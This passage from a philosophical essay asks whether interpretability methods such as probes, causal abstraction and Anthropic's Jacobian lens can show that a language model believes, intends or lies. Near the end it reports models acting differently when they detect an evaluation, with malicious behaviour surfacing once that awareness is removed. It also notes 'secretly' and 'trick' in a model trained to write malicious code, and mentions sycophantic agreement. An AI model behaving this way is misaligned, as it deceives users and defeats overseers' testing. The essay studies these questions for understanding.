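A common reply is that such an interpretation of the wall works only after the fact, so we can't use it to work out what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a different key. The account of the cosine circuit, however, implies that a different hint will produce a different cosine, and the experiments confirm this. The conditions that Templeton and colleagues set for trusting a feature's label also limit how we can interpret the feature. If we renamed the "4" features "Tuesday", for example, we would have trouble explaining why dividing what they represent by five makes the model write an 8.

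This reply shows that the arithmetical description captures something real about how the network works, but not that the features are about the number four independently of us. Searle could accept every experimental result and still insist that the network only moves voltages in a way that people find useful to describe as division.

However, his objection concerns aboutness, which an explanation of deception does not have to explain. Even if the "4" features represent four only because we interpret them that way, they don't deceive anyone, so explaining how a misleading answer arises from them is not circular. Searle's argument would instead imply that the network has no beliefs or intentions, because neither it nor its parts are about anything in their own right. On the richer definition, it could then never deceive at all. We would still want to know how it came to mislead people, and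 for the cosine we could give the same four steps. That explanation does need an interpreter who reads "0.8" and draws the wrong conclusion, but this interpreter is the user, whose mind we were not trying to explain.

### Stopping at the label

A more practical worry is that researchers will split deception into simpler mental capacities and stop there. Dennett compared the mental terms in a theory to loans of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay by explaining those terms in non-mental ones. If a theory splits deception into five ingredients and describes each in mental terms, all five still need that explanation.

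Popular accounts of the cosine circuit can easily bring back the mental terms that the explanation was meant to replace. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum page for *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about the research, Claude "decides on the number that the calculation should end up at". But the number came from the user, and the graph shows no decision. Replacing "decides on" with "takes from the hint" would describe the circuit more accurately without losing anything.

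Descriptions of the features are also provisional. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* found it unsatisfying to be told that a cluster of features "seems to roughly correlate" with some topic, but he thought the clusters were real and hoped researchers would break them down further.

One argument for stopping early is that every explanation stops somewhere, and where it may stop depends on the question. We can explain deception using parts that believe things, provided we say so and don't claim to have explained belief. Replacing a mental term with a simpler one is also useful, even if the simpler one still needs explaining. Once researchers had replaced "knows which questions it can answer" with "recognises the name", they could predict when the model would answer without having the information instead of declining, which they could not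 have done from the original description alone.

### Do the parts have to be simpler?

Figdor thinks the parts of a mind do not have to be less clever than the whole. Scientists often explain what something does by pointing to parts that do the same thing. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and a machine lifts boxes because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. She sees no reason why psychology should be different.

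Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, had considered similar examples and reached a less radical conclusion. An animal may digest its dinner partly because a parasite in its gut can digest. This is a good explanation of how that particular dinner got digested, but not of what digestion is, since the parasite digests too. Likewise, if surgeons found intelligent little men in someone's head, the discovery would explain much of his behaviour, but not what seeing or remembering is. So a part that deceives could explain why a model misled someone on a particular occasion, as the two dishonest salesmen explained the firm's bad year, but we need simpler parts to explain what deceiving consists of.

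Figdor replies that explaining a capacity by simpler parts is only one way to make it less mysterious. We understand rotation well enough to attribute it to planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei because we are familiar with things that spin and have equations that distinguish rotation from other movements. She thinks psychology is beginning to acquire such equations. The drift-diffusion model of simple decisions, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, predicts how people trade accuracy for speed. Researchers have also applied it to fruit flies. If it fitted a group of neurons equally well, she would see no reason to deny that the neurons make decisions.

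Even if Figdor is right about deciding, her argument does not yet show that a circuit can deceive. Game theorists have formal models of deceptive signals, but these also cover fireflies that attract prey by imitating the mating flashes of another species. Such models fit the weaker definition of deception, which leaves out beliefs and intentions. A circuit could satisfy one of them without having any idea what anyone else believes.

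## What must be shown before a part is called a belief or an intention?

An explanation of deception may rely on parts that believe or intend something, as long as none of them deceives anyone. This is only useful if the network has such parts, and labeling a direction "belief" does not show that it has them.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a research programme for finding propositional attitudes in AI systems. These are states such as believing, wanting and intending, each of which is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. For example, one person can believe that it is hot outside, another can want it to be, and a third can suppose it for the sake of argument.

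Chalmers thinks we need to know a system's attitudes because we learn too little from the concepts active in it. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents that banks often refuse loans to a certain group might believe this or have it as a goal.

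His main challenge, "thought logging", is to build a program that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might begin with the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects this to take decades.

One can already produce a kind of log by running a sparse autoencoder on every token and recording the active features. But most entries would be concepts rather than propositions, and some would not even be concepts. Chalmers points out that a "sycophancy" feature may be active when a model flatters someone, and one can flatter without having the concept of flattery. Feng and colleagues got closer to propositions. They trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. Together, the probes could recover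 the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. However, this works only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance.

Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat has these on his account, because it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70. This lets researchers study goals and models of the world without first settling a philosophical dispute, but it makes attitudes very easy to have. To deceive, a system needs a state that functions much more like a belief than the thermostat's does.

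### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it should mostly mark true statements as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it should treat a statement and its negation as opposites, give the same verdict when someone rephrases the statement, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
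- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: it should help determine what the model does.

These conditions apply to something inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly for language models. For example, we can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether the model would care about money.

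Although beliefs can be false, Herrmann and Levinstein defend the accuracy condition because they think a model's true beliefs should help explain why it answers questions well. If they don't, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare attributing beliefs to a model with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy.

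This restricts the test to statements whose truth is well settled, and among those, truth correlates with many other properties. For example, most Westerners believe nearly every settled truth, and anyone can check it online. A representation of what people generally believe would therefore pass the accuracy test. That representation would be the wrong one for detecting lies, because a liar's statement conflicts with what she herself believes, whatever everyone else thinks.

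Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that strongly believes it is even should not also strongly believe it is odd. However, a part that represents "most Westerners believe it" rather than "it is true" would be roughly coherent too, so Herrmann and Levinstein think neither condition is enough without the others.

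Under the four conditions, if we call a direction a belief, we predict that it will still separate true from false sentences when they are rephrased or cover new subjects, and that changing it will change the model's answers. We would predict none of this if we called it only "a direction that separated true from false sentences in our data", so the word "belief" passes the deletion test. But a researcher who uses the word has to check those predictions.

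### The probe that could not handle "not"

Azaria and Mitchell ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in 2023. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly". The probe was impressively accurate.

In an earlier paper, Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. They added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", and on a set of common facts the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and training method. Guessing would give about 50 percent. Training the probe on other negated sentences first didn't help. A method from Burns and colleagues, based on coherence instead of accuracy, also proved fragile.

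Later work was more encouraging. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear separation between true and false statements in sufficiently large models, which carried over from one set of statements to another. By intervening on the activations, they could also make a model treat a true statement as false or a false one as true, so the separation is not a mere by-product of the model's processing.

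Bürger and colleagues then proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One is a general truth direction, g. The other, q, depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version of their proposal, the activations for a sentence are

> h = m + t·g + t·p·q

where m is an average, t is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones.

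This would explain why the early probes failed. Among affirmative sentences, true and false ones differ along g + q, so a probe trained only on these will learn that direction. Among negated sentences, they differ along g − q. If we apply the probe to a negated sentence, truth contributes

> t·(g − q) · (g + q) = t·(|g|² − |q|²)

to its score. If g and q are equally long, this is zero and the probe can only guess. If q is longer, the probe will tend to call true sentences false. An accuracy of 40 to 60 percent is roughly what we would expect.

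Friedman and Duede suspect that a second truth direction, especially one the model seldom uses, makes these states less like human beliefs. But a belief need not be encoded in a single direction, and a human belief presumably depends on a great many neurons. The important question is whether the rest of the network uses the two directions together, and Friedman and Duede report that other philosophers still find the evidence about use unclear. They themselves concluded in May 2026 that there is no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

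Researchers have also tried to change what a model believes. One group found the layers that mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained them to produce "Rome". Chalmers notes that the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would probably name it, so the edit seems to have produced something less coherent than a belief.

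### Information, use and error

Before asking whether a state is a belief, we can ask whether it represents anything at all. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests. The state must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent.

A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only sequences of moves, shows how these requirements apply. Researchers trained probes to read the position of the pieces from the network's activations, such as whether a black piece was on the square e4. The probes succeeded, which shows that the activations carry this information. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network began to predict moves that suited a white piece, which shows that it uses the information. After the change,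 its activations no longer match the board, because the moves it was given put a black piece on e4. We can say that the network misrepresents the board only because its predictions still make sense for some board, though not the actual one.

Even the first test depends on choosing the right concept. Friedman and Duede mention that probes for the Othello network gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Researchers who used only the wrong labels might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

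A state that passes all three tests may still not be a belief. If someone asks a model to suppose that dinosaurs survived and describe modern farming, some internal state might represent living dinosaurs, influence the answer and be wrong. But the model would not have to believe that they survived.

### What the model can put into words

The most detailed recent evidence about use comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a simple question: if we changed the activations at one layer slightly, how would this change what the model says now or later? They computed

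> J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand prompts, where h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model say. Because J is an average, it picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, and not just what it is about to say in one particular text.

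In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

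The researchers considered whether the model's representation of "spider" might simply contain some of its representation of "8". They found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the concept before it works out the number.

They also tested how much of an ordinary probe's direction the model uses in its reasoning. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the unspoken concept and split it into the part that the lens could express in words and the remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in only 6 percent when the researchers prevented it from influencing the verbalizable part. So most of what a probe detects can be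 information that the model hardly uses for this kind of reasoning.

Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and changed its representation of the language, for example from "Spanish" to "French". The model then said that a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but it affected only some of the answers.

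What the altered model said suggests that it believed the passage was in French, but what it wrote suggests that it didn't. Similarly, a person might use the subjunctive correctly but give the wrong answer when asked what mood the verb is in. We would probably say that she has a false belief about the verb and a skill that doesn't depend on that belief. If we treat the model the same way, the representation in the lens is the better candidate for a belief, because it affects both reports and inferences. It is also the better candidate for explaining a lie, because a lie is an assertion. But a model could also mislead people through its skills, and this representation would not explain how.

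The lens cannot by itself identify beliefs, because it shows which words a model is representing but not the model's attitude toward them. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top of the list. The model was presumably thinking about oranges, in whatever sense it thinks, without believing anything about them. Similarly, "spider" alone does not show whether the model believes that the animal is a spider or is wondering whether it is. The question and answer make this clear in the spider experiment, but they may not in a conversation where a model might be lying. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases.

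Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the small part of our brain activity that we have access to, such as a plan for where to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. For our purposes, it is enough that the model can report these representations and reason with them, because deception depends more on those abilities than on experience.

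### Translating between a network and a theory

Swapping one concept for another tests one prediction at a time. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and others have applied to neural networks, tests a whole theory of what a network is doing. It compares the network with a simpler, high-level model whose variables might have names such as "believes the statement". A translation connects the two by saying which states of the network correspond to which values of the variables. The theory passes if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the high-level model:

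> T(change(N)) = change′(T(N))

Here N is the state of the network on some input, T is the translation, and change′ is the high-level counterpart of the change. The equation has to hold for every input and every change that the theory covers.

Suppose our high-level model has two binary variables. B is 1 if the system takes a statement to be true, and Y is 1 if it answers "yes". The theory is that Y = B, meaning that the system says what it believes. The network has two units, u and v, which are both 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. It answers "yes" exactly when u is 1, and nothing depends on v.

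A probe on either unit would classify statements as true or false with perfect accuracy. So we can translate B as u or as v, and both translations fit everything we observe if we leave the network alone. They differ when we give the network a true statement and switch one of the units off.

| Translation | Change to the network | Network's answer | High-level prediction when B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
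| B is u | Set u to 0 | No | No |
| B is v | Set v to 0 | Yes | No |

The second translation fails, so v is not the belief in this theory, even though it carries the same information as u.

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead us. Suppose we rewire the network so that it answers "yes" if at least one unit is 1. Setting only u or only v to 0 leaves the answer at "yes", but setting both to 0 changes it to "no". The pair carries the belief although neither unit is necessary, so testing the units one at a time could lead us to conclude wrongly that neither matters. Real networks often have backup routes like this, so removing a part that the network normally uses may change nothing.

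Causal abstraction requires more than a theory that predicts the right outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. If a model says "yes" because the user seems to want it to, but researchers test only statements on which users are right, a theory that the model says "yes" because it believes the statement could be behaviourally faithful. The theory's intermediate steps would still differ from the model's.

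### When the translation does all the work

If the translation can be as complicated as we like, we can find a belief almost anywhere. Suppose a network answers factual questions correctly, and let the vehicle of B be the sentence the user typed. Our translation looks the sentence up in an encyclopedia and sets B to 1 if it is true. To change B from 1 to 0, we replace the sentence with a false one. The network then says "no", as the theory predicts, and the equation holds for every statement. But all the knowledge came from the translation, and we have found the "belief" in the user's typing, before the network has done anything with it.

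Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that unrestricted translations are a general problem for causal abstraction. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), Sutter's team proved that existing methods can generally produce explanations even for random networks, which have learned nothing.

One remedy is to restrict the translation, for example by letting it read only a single direction, so that it can't compute much itself. But the restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and that assumption can be wrong. If Bürger and colleagues are right, a translation that reads only one direction might miss part of how a model represents truth. So researchers who say that a network contains a belief should also say how complicated a translation they needed to find it.

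The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested so many places in the brain that some matched by chance.

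Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with the language model BERT after replacing all its learned weights with random numbers. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe could also predict this better than chance on sentences it had not seen in training.

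Chance may explain some of the correlations, but the probe succeeds because random weights transform the words of a review without erasing the differences between them. A sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The information it finds comes from the sentence, not from anything the network has worked out about it.

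An obvious check is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and accept a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. Méloux and colleagues found that this removes some false discoveries from probing and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller, but they call it "a very low bar". A trained network could pass this check by representing whether a statement sounds like an encyclopedia. Random networks presumably don't represent this, but representing it is not the same as believing that the statement is true.

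Herrmann and Levinstein add a further check with their conditions. They attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and a random network has no success to explain. A probe that reads sentiment from random BERT passes something like the accuracy test, but it would be odd to attribute beliefs about films to a network that can't use those beliefs.

Méloux and colleagues also argue that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If two routes can each produce an answer, a circuit containing only one of them will pass the usual tests, whichever one it is. They think there may still be a single best explanation once researchers have said which questions it has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. Someone who claims to have found *the* belief behind an answer should therefore say which alternatives the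 tests ruled out.

### Planning a rhyme

Intentions have had less attention than beliefs. Iwan Williams has examined whether any states of language models meet the conditions that philosophers usually set for intentions. Friedman and Duede report his five conditions. An intention has the function of making the world fit its content, it can concern something well in the future, and it can be abstract enough to be carried out in several ways. It also involves commitment, in that someone who has decided to do something stops deliberating and is reluctant to start again. And it fits into larger plans.

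Williams considers two kinds of internal state. A function vector represents a task the model has picked up from a few examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word, and makes the model carry out that task. An output feature makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, sometimes long before the word appears. He concludes that both can be abstract and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, and that both plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent.

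The clearest example comes from rhyming. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" in the lens before the model had written any of the second line. When they replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change affected "morning" as well as the rhyme, so the planned word influenced how the model prepared for it. Calling this state an intention to end the line with "fight" therefore conveys that the model will choose its earlier words to fit, which "a feature for 'fight' is active" does not.

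Williams is less sure about commitment. In another rhyming task, the model seemed to settle on one rhyme while an alternative still influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. We don't usually think of someone who has made up her mind this way. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

Friedman and Duede reply that people do something similar when they keep a Plan B. Someone who intends to take the 8:15 train may choose a route to the station that passes the bus stop. The bus influences her route, but she still intends to take the train. The comparison shows that an alternative can influence a committed planner, but not that the model is committed. We could try to test this by offering the model a slightly better rhyme halfway through the line. A committed planner would sometimes keep the original word even though it would have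 chosen the other one at the start.

An intention to deceive would require more than any of this, because it involves a plan about what another person will believe after reading the words. The planned rhyme is only a plan about the model's own next words. Gurnee and colleagues report that in a model trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick". This is suggestive and would justify a closer look at what the model was doing. But the words don't show who is to be tricked into believing what, or whether they reflect the model's aim or its opinion of the code.

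### Believing or only accepting

Friedman and Duede object more generally to looking for attitudes inside a network, because they think the methods can't distinguish belief from acceptance, an attitude described by the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to rely on it when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent when she plans his defence, but privately believe that he is guilty.

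Acceptance could pass most of the tests so far, since it influences what someone does, has to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while what we accept also depends on what is at stake. The barrister would not rely on her client's innocence when deciding whether to lend him her house keys. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are much too coarse to detect this difference, and that we have to observe how a model behaves in many settings.

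They are right about probes as researchers have mostly used them. If a probe is trained only on isolated statements labelled true or false, nothing in its training distinguishes what the model believes from what it accepts. But this is a limitation of the training examples more than of examining a model's internals. Suppose that a user asks a model to assume, for an exercise, that a bridge can carry ten tonnes, and to plan deliveries across it. Later, the user mentions that a driver is about to take an eight-tonne lorry across the real bridge, where a sign gives the limit as six tonnes. We could apply a truth probe throughout the conversation. If its score for "the bridge can carry ten tonnes" stayed low while the model was planning deliveries on that basis, we would have evidence that the model only accepted the statement, which the delivery plans alone could not provide. Friedman and Duede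 point out that developing a suitable set of examples would be a research task in itself.

Williams and colleagues' best example of why behaviour matters comes from research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces more local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Observing behaviour guided their research into what happens inside the fish but didn't replace it. Williams and colleagues recommend the same approach for neural networks. They think a model's unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, and the ways it breaks down, can help researchers choose between theories of its mechanism.

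Behavioural evidence has limits when the question is about deception. Friedman and Duede mention that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, which would undermine the kind of study they want. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude models sometimes represented an evaluation as "fake" or "fictional", and that removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. In such a case, researchers who only watched the model's behaviour would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

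Whether a false statement is a lie depends partly on whether the speaker believes it or only accepts it. When Gemini repeated a prompt's claim that it was Qwen, it was not lying if the prompt had changed what it believed. But if it only accepted the name for the conversation, as an actor accepts a character's name, it told its user something it did not believe. A researcher could test this by giving it strong evidence that it is Gemini, or by telling it that an engineer will shut down the wrong server if it gives the wrong name, and then checking whether its internal representation of who it is changes along with its answer.

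## Does what a part represents help explain what it does?

When researchers replaced the representation of "spider" inside a language model with that of "ant", its answer changed from 8 legs to 6. But they did this by changing a list of numbers, and the later layers would have responded to the new numbers in the same way whatever those numbers represented.

Suppose a feature in a model represents lying. The text, the weights and the resulting activations already determine how probable each next word is, so it is hard to see what we could add to the explanation by saying that the feature represents lying rather than something else.

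Dretske discussed the same problem about people in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, and the words she sings have a meaning, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). If she sang nonsense at the same pitch and volume, the glass would still break.

An explanation of deception that cites a feature for lying can therefore meet Dretske's requirement even if saying what the feature represents adds nothing to the explanation.

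### Quarters and counterfeits

The worry comes from the view that what a state represents depends on its relations to things elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) illustrates this with an example from Dretske. A coin is a quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but a vending machine responds only to the coin's physical make-up, so a good counterfeit works just as well. Similarly, a feature represents lying partly because of how it relates to texts in which people lie, but the next layer of the network receives only the feature's activity. According to *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, it would seem to take magic for someone's relation to Chicago to be directly responsible for what he does in London.

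*The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (Knoll, 2015) describes the same worry about computation in general. A computer's states affect one another through their formal properties, so it seems we could replace one content with another without changing the explanation.

### Triggering and structuring

Dretske accepts that content triggers nothing, but he thinks it helps explain why a trigger has the effect it does. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, and the strip closed a circuit that started the motor. The rise in temperature is the *triggering cause*, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening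 the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or wired it up as a joke. The reason the thermostat was connected to the door is the *structuring cause*, and we would not discover it by studying the strip and the motor. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

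For Dretske, an animal's behaviour is the process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, not just the movement. So when we ask why an animal behaved as it did, we may be asking why C causes M rather than something else.

A thermostat's wiring depends on the beliefs of whoever installed it, so it cannot help to explain what beliefs are. Dretske therefore needs a case in which something acquires its wiring because of what it indicates, without anyone having planned it. His main example is a rat that learns to press a lever:

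1. Before training, the rat already has an internal state C that occurs when a light is on. C indicates the light, much as a compass needle indicates north, but it does not make the rat press anything.
2. An experimenter arranges for the lever to deliver food only while the light is on.
3. The rat happens to press the lever at the right time and gets food. After this has happened often enough, C begins to cause pressing.
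4. C acquires this effect because it indicates the light. Learning would not have given the same role to a state that came and went regardless of the light.
5. C now has the function of indicating the light. Dretske says that it therefore represents the light, and he counts it as a simple belief.

Dretske calls this process recruitment. A complete description of the rat's nerves might show how the light makes it press the lever, but Lockery and Stich point out that it would not explain why the rat presses when its identical twin does not. To explain that, we need to know what happened to each rat.

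### Does gradient descent recruit features?

Developers train language models by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the model's error. Consider a connection of weight w from a feature to the output for the word "caught". With the usual measure of error, one training example changes the weight by

> Δw = η · a · (y − p)

where η is a small step size, a is the feature's activity, y is 1 if the next word really is "caught" and 0 if it isn't, and p is the probability the model gave it.

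Suppose that 20 of 100 passages are about someone telling a lie. The next word is "caught" in ten of these and in none of the other 80, and the model initially gives "caught" a probability of 0.1 after every passage. If a feature has an activity of 1 on the lying passages and 0 elsewhere, the changes to its connection to "caught" add up to η(10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1), or 8η, where η is the learning rate. A second feature has an activity of 1 on 20 passages with no special connection to lying, two of which continue with "caught". The changes to its connection add up to η(2 × 0.9 − 18 × 0.1), which is zero. Training therefore strengthens the first feature's connection and leaves the second's unchanged, which looks much like Dretske's fourth step.

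One difference is that a network's connections exist before training starts, although their weights are random. Lockery and Stich considered a similar difference in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, this strengthens that neuron's existing connection to the neurons that withdraw the gill, but not the connections from unpaired sensory neurons. Lockery and Stich argue that this still counts as recruitment, because what matters is why learning favoured one neuron over another, not whether it grew a new connection or strengthened an old one.

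A more serious difference is that C indicated the light before the rat learned anything, whereas a random network probably has no feature that reliably correlates with lying. Gradient descent has to build the indicator and connect it at the same time. But even random weights preserve some differences between texts, so some direction will correlate weakly with lying from the start. Training can strengthen that direction's outgoing connections because of this correlation, and then adjust the weights leading into it so that the correlation improves. Each change depends on what the direction already indicated, however weakly.

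It is harder to say what the feature indicated. Lockery and Stich raise this problem with a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul. The bird also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine, and a few monarchs taste fine too. Its internal state therefore correlates with monarchs, with monarchs and viceroys together, and with foul-tasting monarchs. The bird learned only from the foul-tasting ones, so on Dretske's theory the state should represent those alone. Lockery and Stich find this implausible, because the bird cannot tell a foul-tasting monarch from any other. But if the state represents everything that triggers it, it can never misrepresent anything.

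Our feature is correlated with lies, descriptions of lies, and passages where "caught" is likely to come next. Only the last of these enters the formula directly, so a strict follower of Dretske might say that the feature represents only a fact about the next word. One can reply that "caught" is likely in these passages because their writers were describing liars and knew what tends to happen to them. If they had been writing about honest people, the connection would not have grown. This makes lying part of the explanation, but it does not settle whether the feature represents lying itself or only talk of lying. That difference matters if we want to use the feature to detect when a model is lying.

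### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose that network A acquired its weights by training, and that network B has exactly the same weights although nobody trained it. Given the same text, they assign the same probabilities to every next word. Once we know the weights, the history makes no further difference to the prediction:

> P(output | text, weights, history) = P(output | text, weights)

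So an explanation of how A produced a particular answer also works for B. But the explanation of why a feature has its connections depends on how B got its weights.

Suppose someone copied B's weights from A. The connection in B then has its strength because the connection in A had that strength, and the connection in A had it because of what the feature indicated in training. Lying is therefore part of the explanation in both networks. A defender of Dretske needs this result, because most models in use are copies of weights trained elsewhere, and they would represent nothing if copying destroyed content.

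If a programmer wrote the weights by hand, she might have connected the feature to "caught" because she knew it would be active on passages about lying. What the feature indicates would then explain the connection through her beliefs, as with the thermostat. This is a good explanation of the connection, but it could not be part of a theory of where beliefs come from.

Finally, suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights. Lying would then have nothing to do with why the feature is connected as it is. Dretske would have to say that the feature represents nothing, at least until the network learns something, even though it works exactly as A's feature does.

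Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a similar case against the theory. He argues that if we became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain what he did by citing his reasons. Ludwig concludes that when we ask why someone opened a window, we are not asking about his learning history. Dretske could reply with his example of a perfect counterfeit banknote, which can buy dinner without being money. But the banknote's history doesn't help explain how it bought the dinner, so this reply concedes much of Ludwig's point. Content can explain how A got its wiring, but not how the accidental network got the same wiring, and it doesn't explain how either of them works.

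### Content that arrives too late

Ludwig also argues that content, as Dretske understands it, cannot explain even the wiring. C represents the light only once it has acquired the function of indicating it, and by then C already causes pressing. So C cannot have come to cause pressing because it represented the light, just as a firm cannot have hired a woman because she was already its employee. The earlier fact that C *indicated* the light explains the wiring. Ludwig asks why we should not simply mention that fact, even if the word "represents" points to it.

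We can take his advice for neural networks. We can say "The connection grew because the feature was active on passages about lying" without claiming that the feature represented anything at the time. But we still need the word "lying", since the explanation would be false with "bridges" in its place. Ludwig's objection therefore counts against Dretske's claim that *having* a content explains behaviour, but we can still use the word that names the content in the explanation.

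His other main objection is that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may say nothing, hit you, or spend months planning to embarrass you in public, depending on what else he believes and wants. If C came to represent something by causing M, it is unclear how this history could explain why C causes something quite different next week. The rule-breaking features in Claude Mythos Preview were similarly unpredictable. Gradient descent adjusts a feature's many connections together, over a huge range of texts, so the history covers much more than one movement. But it may be of little help in predicting what the feature will do in a conversation unlike anything in training.

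Knoll sees this flexibility as a reason to use content. He argues that we can explain highly self-contained processes, including early stages of perception, as computations without content. We need content when anything the system has learned could affect the process, because we can then only use content to decide which states count as the same. The insulted man's possible reactions have no movement in common, but they all stem from a belief that you insulted him. In a network, we can identify a "say 8" feature by its effect, but we could not identify a belief about the user this way if its effects depended on everything else in the conversation. Knoll's general rule, which he calls "Pylyshyn's Razor" after the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, is to drop content wherever an explanation loses nothing without it.

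### If the weights are enough

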